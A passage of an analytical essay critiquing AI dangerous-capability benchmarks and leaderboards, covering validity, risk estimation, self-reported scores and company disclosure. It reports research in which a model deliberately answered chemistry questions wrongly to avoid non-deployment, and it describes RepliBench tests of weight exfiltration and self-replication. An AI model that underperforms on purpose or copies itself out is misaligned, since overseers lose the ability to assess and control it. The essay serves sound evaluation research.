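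The most thorough objection to both kinds of page is that a benchmark score leaves out the person who would do the harm. Carter Musheno, an intern in the Strategic Technologies Program at CSIS, explains this with ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor. Its height represents how hard that point is to reach, not how bad the outcome would be. The ladder is the expertise, money, equipment, materials and contacts the actor already has, and AI can add rungs to it. The important measure is the distance remaining between the top of the ladder and the gate.

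Musheno uses an example from biology to show why the actor matters. In work that appeared in August 2026, researchers used AI models trained on genomes to design thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300 and obtained 16 viable viruses. The project also needed expert researchers, specially adapted models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. Musheno concludes that such a tool could strengthen a well-equipped laboratory or a skilled insider, while a novice would still lack most of what the work requires. The model would have the same capability score whoever used it.

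He therefore wants evaluations to report six things:

- the harmful outcome and the threshold for it
- the actor, and what that actor already has
- the obstacle that the model removes or weakens
- the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise
- the human and physical obstacles that remain
- whether the same capability also helps defenders

A leaderboard percentage alone provides none of these. Musheno proposes that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation coordinate tests of what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model.

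In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) draw on safety engineering to reach a similar position. They reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and concluded that these are an inadequate basis for claiming that a deployed system is safe. A typical benchmark measures how often a model fails on a fixed set of prompts. Estimating the risk also requires knowing how often people send such prompts in real use and how much damage a failure does.

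Suppose two chatbots have the same benchmark score because each gives a harmful answer to 2% of dangerous requests. If one receives a dangerous request in every 1,000 conversations and the other in every 10,000, the first gives 20 harmful answers per million conversations and the second gives two. Yu and colleagues did this kind of calculation with estimates of real-world use and found that systems with similar scores can differ about tenfold in implied risk.

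Yu and colleagues also object that safety benchmarks seldom have a reference point outside the test. Thermometers agree because their makers calibrate them against physical reference points, such as the freezing point of water. Without an equivalent for safety benchmarks, halving a model's score for toxic language does not necessarily halve the harm to its users. Yu and colleagues still want to improve benchmarks rather than abolish them. They suggest treating the failure rate on a test as a lower bound on the failure rate in use and adding a safety margin, as engineers do when they design for loads they cannot predict exactly.

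Ho and Berg looked at the biological-risk evaluations of eight AI companies and judged that low benchmark scores were good evidence that a model added little risk, but that high scores were much harder to interpret. Making a biological weapon takes a laboratory and manual skill learned through practice, and question sets test neither. Ho and Berg think answering the strongest sceptics will probably require uplift studies in a real laboratory.

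Ho and Berg do not find this uncertainty reassuring. They thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding protections to Claude Opus 4 when it could no longer rule out serious biological risk. They also concede that benchmarks are the only evaluations that people can easily compare over time and across companies. Even laboratory studies could overstate the danger if the task is too simple or participants get a ready-made laboratory, or understate it if participants have less time and determination than a real attacker.

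Models may also hide what they can do. Musheno's earlier article for CSIS describes research by OpenAI and Apollo, a research group that studies deceptive AI behaviour. A model taking a chemistry test found a note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well, and reasoned that it should answer only some of the questions correctly. If this happens in ordinary tests, a low score is less reassuring than Ho and Berg assume. Musheno adds that short benchmarks can miss behaviour that appears only over long tasks or repeated interactions.

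Outsiders can't easily investigate such behaviour because the unreleased models, internal records and relevant staff are inside the companies. Musheno wants independent researchers to have more access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR had a kind of access that no public leaderboard has. In a pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies also shared non-public information, such as how they used those models internally.

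Laboratory trials and inside investigations are too expensive to do for every model, so someone has to decide which models should get one. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises developers to consider early indicators of new capabilities and ways to identify the training runs that need more extensive evaluation. A benchmark could help with that screening even if its score is a poor measure of risk.

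Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has doubts that don't fit neatly into any of the three views. In *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, Ngo (2024) worries that people do much of this work because they feel something must be done and evaluations are something they can do. He distinguishes things that researchers can study rigorously in a laboratory from things that depend on the complexity of the real world. Estimates of the latter involve so many assumptions that an analyst can get almost any result. This counts equally against inferring risk from a benchmark and against using an elaborate risk model to produce a confident number. Ngo also prefers tests that give information across a wide range of ability to tests that matter only around one threshold, which supports tracking trends. He presented these points as concerns, not firm conclusions.

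### Five questions on which the views disagree

Supporters of the three views disagree about what the leaderboards cover, where the scores come from, whether the scores can be compared, how they are combined, and what they mean in the real world. The table lists what each group would expect the evidence to show.

| Question | Publish what exists now | Publish only results from one protocol | Study how harm would happen |
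|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage: do the tests include the capabilities that matter? | Large gaps, which shrink once people can see them | Fewer tests and models, with dependable results for those included | Gaps at the decisive steps, such as laboratory work, and in failures nobody foresaw |
| Provenance: does it matter who reports a score? | Some errors, too small to hide the overall trend | Company scores that differ from independent ones, often in the company's favour | Scores that miss important facts about internal models, even when the tester is independent |
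| Comparability: do scores from different set-ups belong on one chart? | Uncertain rankings but a clear upward trend | Differences between set-ups as large as the differences between models | Comparable scores that still reveal little about actual use or attack |
| Aggregation: does a combined index mean anything? | A fair first impression for non-specialists | A useful summary, provided that every component comes from the same protocol | Weights that reflect neither likelihood nor severity |
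| Real-world meaning: do higher scores mean more danger? | Yes, though nobody can say how much more | Yes for practical ability in the field tested, less certainly for harm | Only for some actors, and only where the model removes a real obstacle |

Questions of provenance and comparability should be the easiest to settle. Outside testers can repeat a company's test and see how far the results differ and in which direction. They can also run the same models in two harnesses. If the scores shift but the trend over a year stays the same, TakeOverBench's approach is good enough to show that capabilities are rising, but not which model is ahead. If the trend depends on the harness, the case for a common protocol becomes much stronger.

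Coverage is harder to test, because a list of benchmarks doesn't show which risks its makers overlooked. Supporters of collecting existing results would cite new tests and reruns as evidence that exposing gaps works. Yu and colleagues would look for harms and failures in real use that none of the benchmarks had covered.

A simple way to check an index is to change the weights and see whether the ranking stays the same. This check matters more for the Center for AI Safety's page, which averages six tests into one number, than for TakeOverBench, which shows nine separate scores. But a ranking could stay the same under every reasonable set of weights and still have little to do with harm, so passing this check would not satisfy Musheno.

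People who share a view also disagree about what the scores mean for the real world. TakeOverBench's owners make the boldest claim. Their *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding* says that they cannot predict how a takeover would unfold, but that such scenarios become possible once AI systems have the listed capabilities. Yet Otto Barten, who wrote the launch post, evidently doesn't think the scores settle the matter, since he is also working on the Observatory's threat-model research, which seeks agreement among researchers.

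SecureBio is in a similar position. According to the summary of its talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, the team tried AI-written protocols in real laboratories and confirmed that the capabilities carry over to practical work. That is better evidence than a question set, but a protocol that works for experienced users may not work for a novice. Mueller and Donoughe, writing for SecureBio, say their plans for 2026 include better understanding how advances in AI translate into actual risk.

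## Which benchmarks are chosen and what they leave out

A test is *valid* if it measures the thing it is named for. Researchers can check this by comparing its tasks with the definition of the capability, or by seeing whether people who have the skill do better on it than people who lack it. The most convincing check would be whether scores predict success at the real activity, but researchers can't ask anyone to build a weapon, so most of the evidence about the validity of dangerous-capability tests concerns the content of their tasks.

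Validity also depends on what someone wants to conclude from a score. On an Epoch AI podcast, the host said that people often describe GPQA Diamond as a test of PhD-level science, even though a model that passes it may be unable to do all the work of a scientist. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, replied that such a model can at least answer other questions of the same kind. Both are right, because a score is good evidence of how a model will do on similar tasks, but weaker evidence of the ability named in the benchmark's label the further that label is from the tasks. TakeOverBench labels each of its nine tests with the name of a danger, and some of these labels are much further from the tasks than others.

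### Virology: a close fit

TakeOverBench defines biological weapons development in three parts: understanding how to engineer and cultivate pathogens, giving usable guidance on producing and deploying a weapon, and making discoveries that enable new weapons. The Virology Capabilities Test covers much of the first part. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* puts the test at 322 questions, though other accounts give 279. Each question describes a laboratory situation and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The test's makers focused on methods that could be used for both research and harm, and on practical knowledge that is hard to find on the web.

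Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on test questions in their own specialties, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, so the test probably doesn't reward textbook knowledge or skill at searching. The low average could also mean that experts would dispute some of the official answers, though other experts' review of the questions reduces that risk.

The test leaves out most of what comes before and after troubleshooting, such as obtaining a pathogen, producing it in quantity and spreading it. It also covers only viruses, not bacteria or toxins. TakeOverBench's owners defend the focus on viruses by citing a 2019 publication by Adalja for the claim that RNA viruses are the class of microbe most likely to cause a catastrophe.

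A single question also can't show whether a model can reliably carry out a long task. Mueller and Donoughe describe another SecureBio test, ABLE, in which AI agents work with specialised biological models, for example to redesign viral proteins. The agents used the protein-design tools effectively but applied their knowledge inconsistently across a multi-step design process. A model could do very well on the Virology Capabilities Test and still be inconsistent in this way.

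TakeOverBench's owners chose the test because the major AI companies share it through the Frontier Model Forum, which makes it close to an agreed standard. Ho and Berg also list it among the three public biology benchmarks that companies use most. Wide use makes scores easier to find and compare, but it isn't evidence that the test is valid. The better reason to choose it is that its questions resemble problems someone working with a dangerous virus would face.

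### ChemBench: general chemistry under a weapons label

TakeOverBench's chemical weapons category includes designing ways to synthesise chemical agents, giving instructions for assembling and deploying a weapon, and discovering new toxic compounds. The benchmark it uses for this category is ChemBench, a set of 2,786 questions with answers. Inspect Evals' *ChemBench*, an entry in a UK government library of ready-to-run tests, says the questions cover a large part of the undergraduate and graduate chemistry curriculum. A good chemistry graduate with no interest in weapons would therefore know much of the material. ChemBench was designed to find the limits of AI models as tools for chemists.

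A low ChemBench score would still be useful evidence, because making a chemical weapon takes ordinary chemistry and a model that failed the benchmark would probably be of little help. But leading models stopped scoring low long ago. Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions*, a news article on the original ChemBench study, reports that models beat human chemists in every topic area, although they could not reliably apply chemical reasoning or judge their own performance. The 66% on TakeOverBench therefore shows that the best listed model knows a lot of chemistry, but ChemBench doesn't test whether the model could help anyone past the difficult steps in making a weapon.

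Some of the listed scores are also hard to explain by differences in chemical knowledge. GPT-4 is listed at 41%, below the older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo at 47%. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, is listed at 1%, while the much smaller Llama 3 8B is at 46%. The 1% is most likely the result of a technical fault, such as answers in a format that the grading software could not read.

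TakeOverBench's *Chemical weapons development* says that ChemSafetyBench deals more directly with safety, but that its results cover outdated models and access to its data is restricted. The site's owners found LabBench promising but without a public leaderboard, and the chemistry part of a test called WMDP showed signs of saturation. They chose ChemBench because it was relevant to chemistry and had a "regularly updated leaderboard". By April 2026, their own entry had not been updated for 13 months, so it no longer offered the current results for which they had passed over a test more directly about safety.

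Chemical risks may be undertested more widely. The blog post *Mind the Chemical Gap* discusses a report from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty banning them. It cites commentary on the report claiming that testers often use biology as a proxy for chemistry, which leaves too little testing of risks specific to chemical weapons. A blog relaying commentary is weak evidence, but the claim is consistent with TakeOverBench's owners having found few suitable tests.

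### MakeMeSay: a word game

In MakeMeSay, a model has to get another AI model to say a secret codeword by steering a natural conversation. The score is the share of games it wins. When a contributor to Inspect Evals ran 20 games with GPT-4o, it won seven and lost six. Four games ended in a breach of the rules, and in the other three the partner noticed the manipulation.

The game tests whether a model can pursue a hidden aim in conversation, but TakeOverBench's definition of persuasion covers much more, including shaping people's beliefs, spreading narratives, and getting people to do things, even unethical ones, that they would otherwise refuse to do. A player that says "umbrella" has not changed any belief or given up anything of value. A model might be excellent at this game and poor at talking someone into a crime or out of a political conviction, and the reverse is just as possible.

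MakeMeSay's other weakness is that it tests whether a model can persuade another model, not a person. In *Persuasion & manipulation*, TakeOverBench's owners acknowledge that persuading models might be qualitatively different from persuading humans, and they call for regular, controlled and ethical studies with people. They found that existing studies of this kind often don't compare several models, as a leaderboard must. They chose MakeMeSay mainly because OpenAI had used it.

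The scores are a rough measure even of performance in the game. All seven are multiples of five, which would fit 20 games per model, though the owners don't give the number of games. With 20 games, a score of 60% would have a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20), or about 11 percentage points, so the lead of Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 (both 60%) over GPT-4o Mini (50%) could easily be chance. The newest model on the list dates from February 2025. This row is almost no help in judging whether current AI systems can manipulate voters or employees.

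### Hacking, replication and AI research: testing the parts

Cybench fits its label better. Zhang and colleagues group its hacking tasks into cryptography, web security, reverse engineering, forensics, exploitation and miscellaneous. TakeOverBench's *Cyber-offense* gives three reasons for choosing it: its focus on security, its nearly 100 academic citations, and its active leaderboard with recent models.

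Cybench's tasks cover finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, two of the five skills in TakeOverBench's definition. The other three are making good decisions after gaining access, evading detection, and planting subtle bugs while working as a coding assistant. A Cybench task ends once the model has the flag, and no defender is watching for intruders. Every task also contains a weakness, because someone designed it to be solvable, whereas an attacker on a real network can't be sure there is one. A high score is therefore good evidence of technical skill but poor evidence that a model could run a whole operation unnoticed.

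RepliBench also breaks a large capability, self-replication, into parts: obtaining resources, copying the model's own parameters out of a secure system, installing them on other computers, and staying there for long periods. It has 86 tasks in 20 families. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models in the original study, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 of the 20 on the hardest versions. A task counts as passed in these figures if at least one of ten attempts succeeds.

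The same model holds TakeOverBench's record of 68%, but according to *RepliBench*, neither it nor the other four models tested posed a credible threat of self-replication at the time. The models could rent computing power and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. An average score can hide these weaknesses. If an escape took four independent steps and a model succeeded at each 68% of the time, it would complete all four about 21% of the time. If it always failed one of the steps, it would never escape, whatever its average.

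TakeOverBench's *Self-proliferation* explains the choice of RepliBench by its size. The alternatives from Google DeepMind and METR have only a few tasks each, too few to show gradual progress. This is a good reason, and RepliBench was probably the best public option. But a reader who doesn't know about the identity checks may misread "self-proliferation: 68%".

For AI development, TakeOverBench uses MLE-bench. OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (2024) describes the benchmark as 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. The agent prepares data, trains models and runs experiments, and its results are compared with those of the human competitors. At launch, the best combination of model and agent software reached medal level in 16.9% of the competitions. That share has since risen to 61%, which shows large progress in ordinary machine-learning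 engineering.

TakeOverBench's scenario of an AI that improves itself depends on finding better ways to build AI, whereas a Kaggle competitor can do well by applying known methods skilfully. *MLS-Bench*, a newer benchmark, addresses this difference with 140 tasks in 12 areas. In each, the agent has to improve one component of a machine-learning system and show that the improvement also works in other settings and at larger scales. These tasks are much closer to research than Kaggle competitions are, so they match the scenario better.

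### Planning, politics and self-knowledge

METR's time horizon comes from agent tasks too. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because benchmark scores were rising quickly but their real-world meaning remained unclear. Task length in human working time is easier to interpret than a percentage score. The first version used three sets of tasks that take people between 1 second and 16 hours.

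*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) points out that all of those tasks involved software engineering or research. METR then estimated time horizons for other activities, including self-driving and operating a computer, but had less robust data for many of them. TakeOverBench's definition of long-horizon planning also includes adapting to adversaries, which writing software seldom requires. In the comments on Otto's launch post, the commenter who knew METR's position said AI systems are currently weak in adversarial settings and in settings with many agents. A long time horizon in programming may therefore overstate how well a model would plan against people trying to stop it.

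The range of the tasks also limits the scores. The longest original task given to a model was 16 hours, which corresponds to 40% on TakeOverBench's 40-hour scale, so any higher percentage based on those tasks would be an extrapolation. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay, adds that the results depend on very few tasks and that their topics are public. A company could train for those topics, perhaps without meaning to, and lengthen its model's time horizon without making it a better planner.

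TakeOverBench uses ForecastBench to measure political strategy, the ability to gain and use influence, and this is the weakest match between a benchmark and its label. ForecastBench tests how well forecasters estimate the probability of future events, using more than 1,000 regularly updated questions. The score starts from the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which TakeOverBench converts so that the worst forecaster in the data has 0% and the best has 100%. Predicting an election may help someone win it, but many good forecasters could not win one. TakeOverBench's *Political strategy* states that ForecastBench "does not directly measure political strategy" and calls it the most suitable option available.

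The leading scores are imperfect measures even of forecasting, because the models received a human crowd's forecast with each question. OpenAI's o3 scored 20% with that help and 8% without it, and GPT-4.5 scored 21% and 6%. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, by the forecasting company Good Judgment, explains the difference by quoting ForecastBench's managers, who reported that GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts it received and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. The best unaided result on TakeOverBench's list is 12%, about half the 23% it displays. Models do have forecasting ability, and the overview *AI forecasting in 2026* ranks them ahead of the public and behind the best human forecasters. But scores achieved with a crowd's forecasts are poor evidence of that ability, and even weaker evidence of political skill.

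The Situational Awareness Dataset measures its subject more directly. Its more than 12,000 questions in seven categories test, for example, whether a model can recognise its own writing, predict its own behaviour and tell a test from real use. TakeOverBench's *Situational Awareness* explains that its scores come from a smaller subset because the full set costs too much to run and no leaderboard had results for recent models.

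The 85% record is less alarming when compared with the lowest scores. Davinci 002, a 2022 language model that nobody would call situationally aware, scored 41%, and the lowest score on the list is 39%. The real range is therefore roughly 40% to 100%. The overall percentage also combines several kinds of self-knowledge, so it doesn't show how well a model detects tests, which is what matters most to the people testing it. Even a model that knows it is being tested may not act differently.

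### No benchmark for deception

TakeOverBench has no benchmark for deception. Otto's launch post lists deception among the nine dangerous capabilities, and *Why TakeOverBench exists* says the site's owners matched benchmarks to all nine. The TakeOverBench home page lists only eight, with no explanation for leaving out deception. A reader who counts nine rows in the results will not notice the omission.

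Suitable benchmarks for deception existed. The Center for AI Safety uses MASK and Machiavelli, and *DeceptionBench* compares models' deceptive behaviour under neutral conditions, when they stand to gain a reward, and under pressure, including over conversations of several turns. These tests mostly measure how readily a model deceives, whereas the listed capability is how well it can deceive. A test that checks for false statements can also miss a model that misleads by omission. But TakeOverBench's owners accepted ForecastBench for political strategy, and it fits that capability much less closely than any of these tests would fit deception.

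The omission also makes low scores in the biology and hacking rows harder to trust, because a model may be hiding what it can do.

### Reviews of benchmark quality

Two broad reviews suggest that these weaknesses are common. Yu and colleagues sorted the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed by whether people are aware of a risk and by whether they have evidence of how it comes about.

| Type of risk | Benchmarks | Example |
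|---|---|---|
| Known and understood | 170 | Resistance to a fixed list of jailbreak prompts |
| Anticipated but not yet well understood | 33 | Automated searches for new ways to cause a familiar failure |
| Documented elsewhere but overlooked in safety testing | 5 | Failure on data unlike the training data |
| Unforeseen | 2 | Herding among several interacting models |

About 81% of the benchmarks thus check for failures that their makers already understood. Only 72 of the 210, or 34%, state which risks they leave out. Another 166, or 79%, rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, which treat a mild failure and a catastrophic one alike. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled justification for their scale. ("Another" here overlaps with the rest: one benchmark can have several of these faults.)

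These percentages don't apply directly to leaderboards of dangerous capabilities, since many of the 210 benchmarks concern bias, toxic language or jailbreaks. Deciding how well people understand a risk also takes judgement, and a different team might group some benchmarks differently. But the imbalance is so large that moderate disagreement would not change the overall result.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviews about 110 publications that criticise benchmarks. It was presented at a 2025 conference on AI, ethics and society. The team started from one well-known critique, followed its references and the later works that cited it, and repeated this for each relevant publication. The publications date from 2014 to 2024, and more than half appeared in 2023 or later.

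They grouped the criticisms into nine issues, including doubtful validity, poor documentation, gaming of results, and risks that nobody thought to test for. One study in their collection found that more than 70% of the datasets in prominent computer-vision papers came from other fields of application, where they served other purposes. Similarly, ChemBench was made for one purpose and gained a second when TakeOverBench gave it a weapons label.

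Eriksson and colleagues looked for criticism of benchmarks and excluded most papers that merely introduce or use one, so their review can't show how common each fault is. It is more useful as a list of faults to check for. Its central recommendation is to examine benchmarks as closely as the models they test.

### Why some dangers are easier to display than others

The choice of benchmarks isn't random, and three pressures push it in predictable directions.

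Some of the most relevant tests are private, because a detailed set of questions and correct answers about making a weapon would help someone trying to make one. SecureBio therefore keeps several tests non-public, including World Class Bio and its tests of molecular biology and human pathogens. Secrecy also keeps the questions out of training data. SecureBio runs the tests itself and can still publish scores, but outsiders can't inspect the questions to judge their validity. An organisation that relies on public benchmarks has to choose from the remaining tests, and those that are safer to publish are likely to contain less about the decisive steps towards harm. This partly explains ChemBench's advantage over ChemSafetyBench.

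Benchmarks favour questions over practical tasks because agent tasks take longer to write and run. TakeOverBench has four question sets and four agent tests, but the question sets contain more than 16,000 questions in total, while Cybench, MLE-bench and RepliBench together have 201 tasks. Even MakeMeSay, which is much simpler than an agent test, took nearly an hour and about 1.7 million tokens (the small units in which models process text) for 20 games on Inspect Evals. Yu and colleagues find a similar tendency in safety benchmarks, which mostly use prompts that are easy to score and leave failures in tool use and multi-step reasoning largely unexplored. Benchmarks therefore give more detailed information about what models know than about which tasks they can complete. Open Philanthropy, which funds new benchmarks, worries that capability evaluation is not mature enough for the role that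 governance plans give it.

Leaderboards tend to keep showing saturated and ageing benchmarks because replacing one breaks the trend line that made it worth showing, and a successor may not exist. On the Epoch AI podcast, the host estimated that most benchmarks now saturate within months and that very good ones last a year or two. Tom Adamczewski, an engineer at Epoch AI, said that many early tasks for his programming benchmark, MirrorCode, became too easy while he was still developing it.

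Burnham thinks people worry too much about benchmark saturation. A saturated benchmark still shows that models can do everything in it, and GPQA Diamond, which took a lot of expert effort to make, lasted about two years before it was saturated. His argument is sound for tests of tasks that would be alarming for models to complete. If models solved every task in RepliBench, that would be important news even though the test could no longer rank them. A perfect score on ChemBench would be much less informative, because it would only confirm that models know a lot of chemistry.

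### Are the gaps themselves a finding?

Supporters of publishing what exists now can accept most of this criticism. Otto presents exposing the gaps as one of the site's purposes, and the lack of a direct test for political strategy becomes clear only when someone tries to fill the nine rows. The explanations on TakeOverBench support him. In them, the owners ask for persuasion studies with people, regret that no leaderboard tracks situational awareness, and say that ForecastBench is a substitute. A researcher looking for a useful benchmark to build could start from these remarks.

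The reply works only where readers can see the gap between a capability's label and what its benchmark tests. TakeOverBench promises to describe the limitations of each benchmark, but for ChemBench and Cybench it mainly explains why it chose them over the alternatives. The warnings about persuasion and political strategy appear in the separate entries for those capabilities, while the overview of all nine gives each a label, a definition and a percentage. Someone who reads only the overview will see "chemical weapons development" at 66% and reasonably assume that somebody has tested that capability.

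A loose substitute can therefore hide a gap that an empty row would expose. If the chemical weapons row read "no suitable public test", funders and governments would have a clearer reason to commission one. The same applies to a row for deception with no score. Empty rows would still show only which dangers on the list that Shevlane and colleagues drew up in 2023 lack a test. They would not show dangers missing from that list, for which Yu and colleagues found the fewest benchmarks.

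## Self-reported, copied and missing results

A well-chosen benchmark is no use until someone runs it on a model and publishes the result. The developer is often the first to do this for a new model. A leaderboard that copies the developer's figures also copies any mistakes in them. The best available evidence suggests that published figures are mostly accurate. Results that companies don't publish, or that nobody has added to a leaderboard, are a bigger problem.

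### How accurate are companies' own figures?

Epoch AI compared developers' claimed scores on GPQA Diamond, the multiple-choice science test, with scores from its own runs. For each of eight developers, it used the model that had performed best in its own tests. It then ran a z-test on each model, dividing the difference between the two scores by the standard error of Epoch AI's score, a measure of how far that score might be off by chance. A z-value above 1.96 or below −1.96 would have counted as a significant difference.

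| Model | Claimed score, % | Epoch AI's score, % | Standard error, points | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | 0.15 |
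| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −1.00 |

No model came close to the limit, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. The comparison includes only seven self-reports. Mistral had published no score, so Epoch AI used a third party's result that Mistral had endorsed.

With these standard errors, a self-reported score had to differ from Epoch AI's by about 4 to 6 points to count as significant, so the test could detect only large exaggerations. Six of the seven self-reported scores were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across the seven was about one point. That could be chance, or developers may get slightly better results from their own models. The threshold was probably too high, because GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions and much of the standard error comes from which questions it happens to include, which affects both scores alike. A question-by-question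 comparison could have detected smaller gaps. An exaggeration of a point or two matters to someone comparing two close models, but hardly to someone following a rise of 20 points.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have failed the same test. Epoch AI had measured its score at 10 points below Anthropic's claim, with a standard error of 3 points, which gives a z-value of about 3.3. The model was not among the eight because Epoch AI used only one model per developer, and Anthropic's was Claude Opus 4.1. The gap probably came from test settings, not dishonesty, but it shows that when one of a company's models passes, its others may not.

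More seriously, Epoch AI didn't check any tests of dangerous capabilities. GPQA Diamond is public and easy to run, so a company that invented a score would risk being caught quickly. But outsiders often can't repeat a biology test with private questions, or a test of a model version without safeguards. Companies also have different incentives on tests of dangerous capabilities, because they may not want a high score.

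A leaderboard that copies accurate scores under one benchmark name may still be comparing results from different tests, because developers don't always run the same problems. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, because of infrastructure difficulties. Suppose a model solves 334 of the 477, or 70%. On the full set it would score 66.8% if it failed all 23 missing problems and 71.4% if it solved them all. That 4.6-point range is far wider than the 0.2-point lead that the Center for AI Safety found for Claude Opus 4.5 over Gemini 3 Pro on this benchmark. OpenAI used 477 problems again for GPT-5, according to the evidence that the Future of Life Institute collected for its winter 2025 index, and Anthropic used a subset of hard problems for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

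### How accurate figures can mislead

An outsider can expose a false figure by repeating the test, but this doesn't help if the figure is correct and the company chose it over several less convenient ones. Selective reporting can therefore mislead readers more than false figures do. A company has at least four choices to make.

A developer that reports its own results chooses which tests to include. If its model beats human experts on two of five biology tests, a report on only the other three could give the impression that the model is below expert level, even if every number is correct. A report on only those two would give the opposite impression.

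The developer also chooses how many attempts to allow. If a model solves a hacking task 30% of the time and the tester counts any success in ten independent attempts as a pass, the chance of a pass is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. For question sets, a developer can instead ask each question several times and submit the most common answer. Epoch AI names this method, majority voting, as a possible way to inflate GPQA Diamond scores, though it found no evidence that the eight developers had used it. Readers need to know which kind of success rate they are looking at, because each is relevant to different threats. The 97% rate is relevant to an attacker who can see at once whether an attempt worked, and so may be able to try ten times, while someone whose failed attempt ruins weeks of laboratory work is closer to the 30% rate.

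Developers often test a model while they are still training it, and the version they release may be more capable. The Future of Life Institute records that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI ran their final safety tests on the released version. It has no such entry for Google DeepMind or Meta, so it is unclear whether they did the same.

The last choice is whether to leave safeguards on during testing. A model that refuses half the questions in a biology test and gets 60% of the others right scores 30% if refusals count as wrong answers. Without its safeguards, it might score about 60%, if the refused questions are no harder than the rest. Anthropic disclosed that its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 included "helpful-only" versions, which the company trains to answer without refusing.

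A developer has to make these choices to report any score, so they don't imply bad faith. But they can all push a result in the same direction, and averaging results across companies won't cancel the bias if the companies share an incentive. It is hard to say how often this happens because outsiders can't count the results that companies withhold, so the best indirect evidence is what companies disclose.

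### What companies disclose

For its indicator on dangerous-capability evaluations, the Future of Life Institute reviewed the documents that eight companies had published on their leading models. It looked at four areas of risk.

| Company and model | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | AI research | Scheming and misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tests and methods, but nothing on chemistry | Tests and methods | Tests and methods | Tests and methods |
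| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Tests and methods | Tests and methods | Tests and methods | Tests and methods |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tests and methods | Tests and methods | Tests and methods | Tests, with methods in a separate paper |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Named benchmarks | Named benchmarks and some methods | No mention | Named benchmarks |
| Meta, Llama 4 | A statement that it ran tests | A general description | No mention | No mention |
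| DeepSeek, R1; Z.ai, GLM-4.6; Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | No mention | No mention | No mention | No mention |

Five of the eight companies mentioned no tests of whether their models could do AI research. Each may have run no test, or run one and kept the result private. A leaderboard that relies on companies' reports has the same empty cell in both cases. Its records will therefore tend to come from the companies that disclose most, which can make those companies look more dangerous than the ones that disclose less.

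The more open companies have gaps too. Anthropic did no internal or external evaluations of chemical risk for Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though an earlier Anthropic model holds the record for chemical weapons development shown on TakeOverBench.

Companies that name the same benchmark may use different parts of it. xAI tested Grok 4 on the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, while Anthropic and OpenAI used the version with images. Google DeepMind skipped two tests in RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, because they needed internet access, which raised security concerns. It disclosed the omission and the reason, so readers can take them into account.

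Disclosure remained uneven in 2026. The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had seven experts grade nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. In risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received C+, Meta D+ and xAI D−, while Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. xAI had still published nothing on AI research capabilities. The grades also cover outside testing, trials with human participants and rewards for people who report vulnerabilities, so they don't measure openness alone. The Institute relied on public documents and a survey that four companies did not answer, so it may have underrated a company that tests carefully but says little about it.

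A reporting standard could make selective reporting easier to spot. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin and colleagues (2025) proposed one for chemical and biological tests because companies' reports often lacked the information outsiders need to judge a test's quality. The standard has 28 criteria in six categories and includes examples of excellent reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to assess existing reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies it to three companies' reports from spring 2025. The companies published these reports before the standard existed, so the comparison shows their ordinary practice rather than attempts to comply.

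STREAM's first version covers only chemistry and biology, and McCaslin and colleagues expected to revise it. It is also better at improving how companies describe the tests they report than at revealing the tests they leave out. To reveal omitted tests, a company would have to publish a list of planned tests beforehand and account for each one afterwards, as medical researchers do when they register a trial. Without waiting for companies, leaderboard owners could show the number of attempts, the model version and whether safeguards were on beside each copied score, and write "not stated" where the company's report omits a detail.

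### Old scores and missing ones

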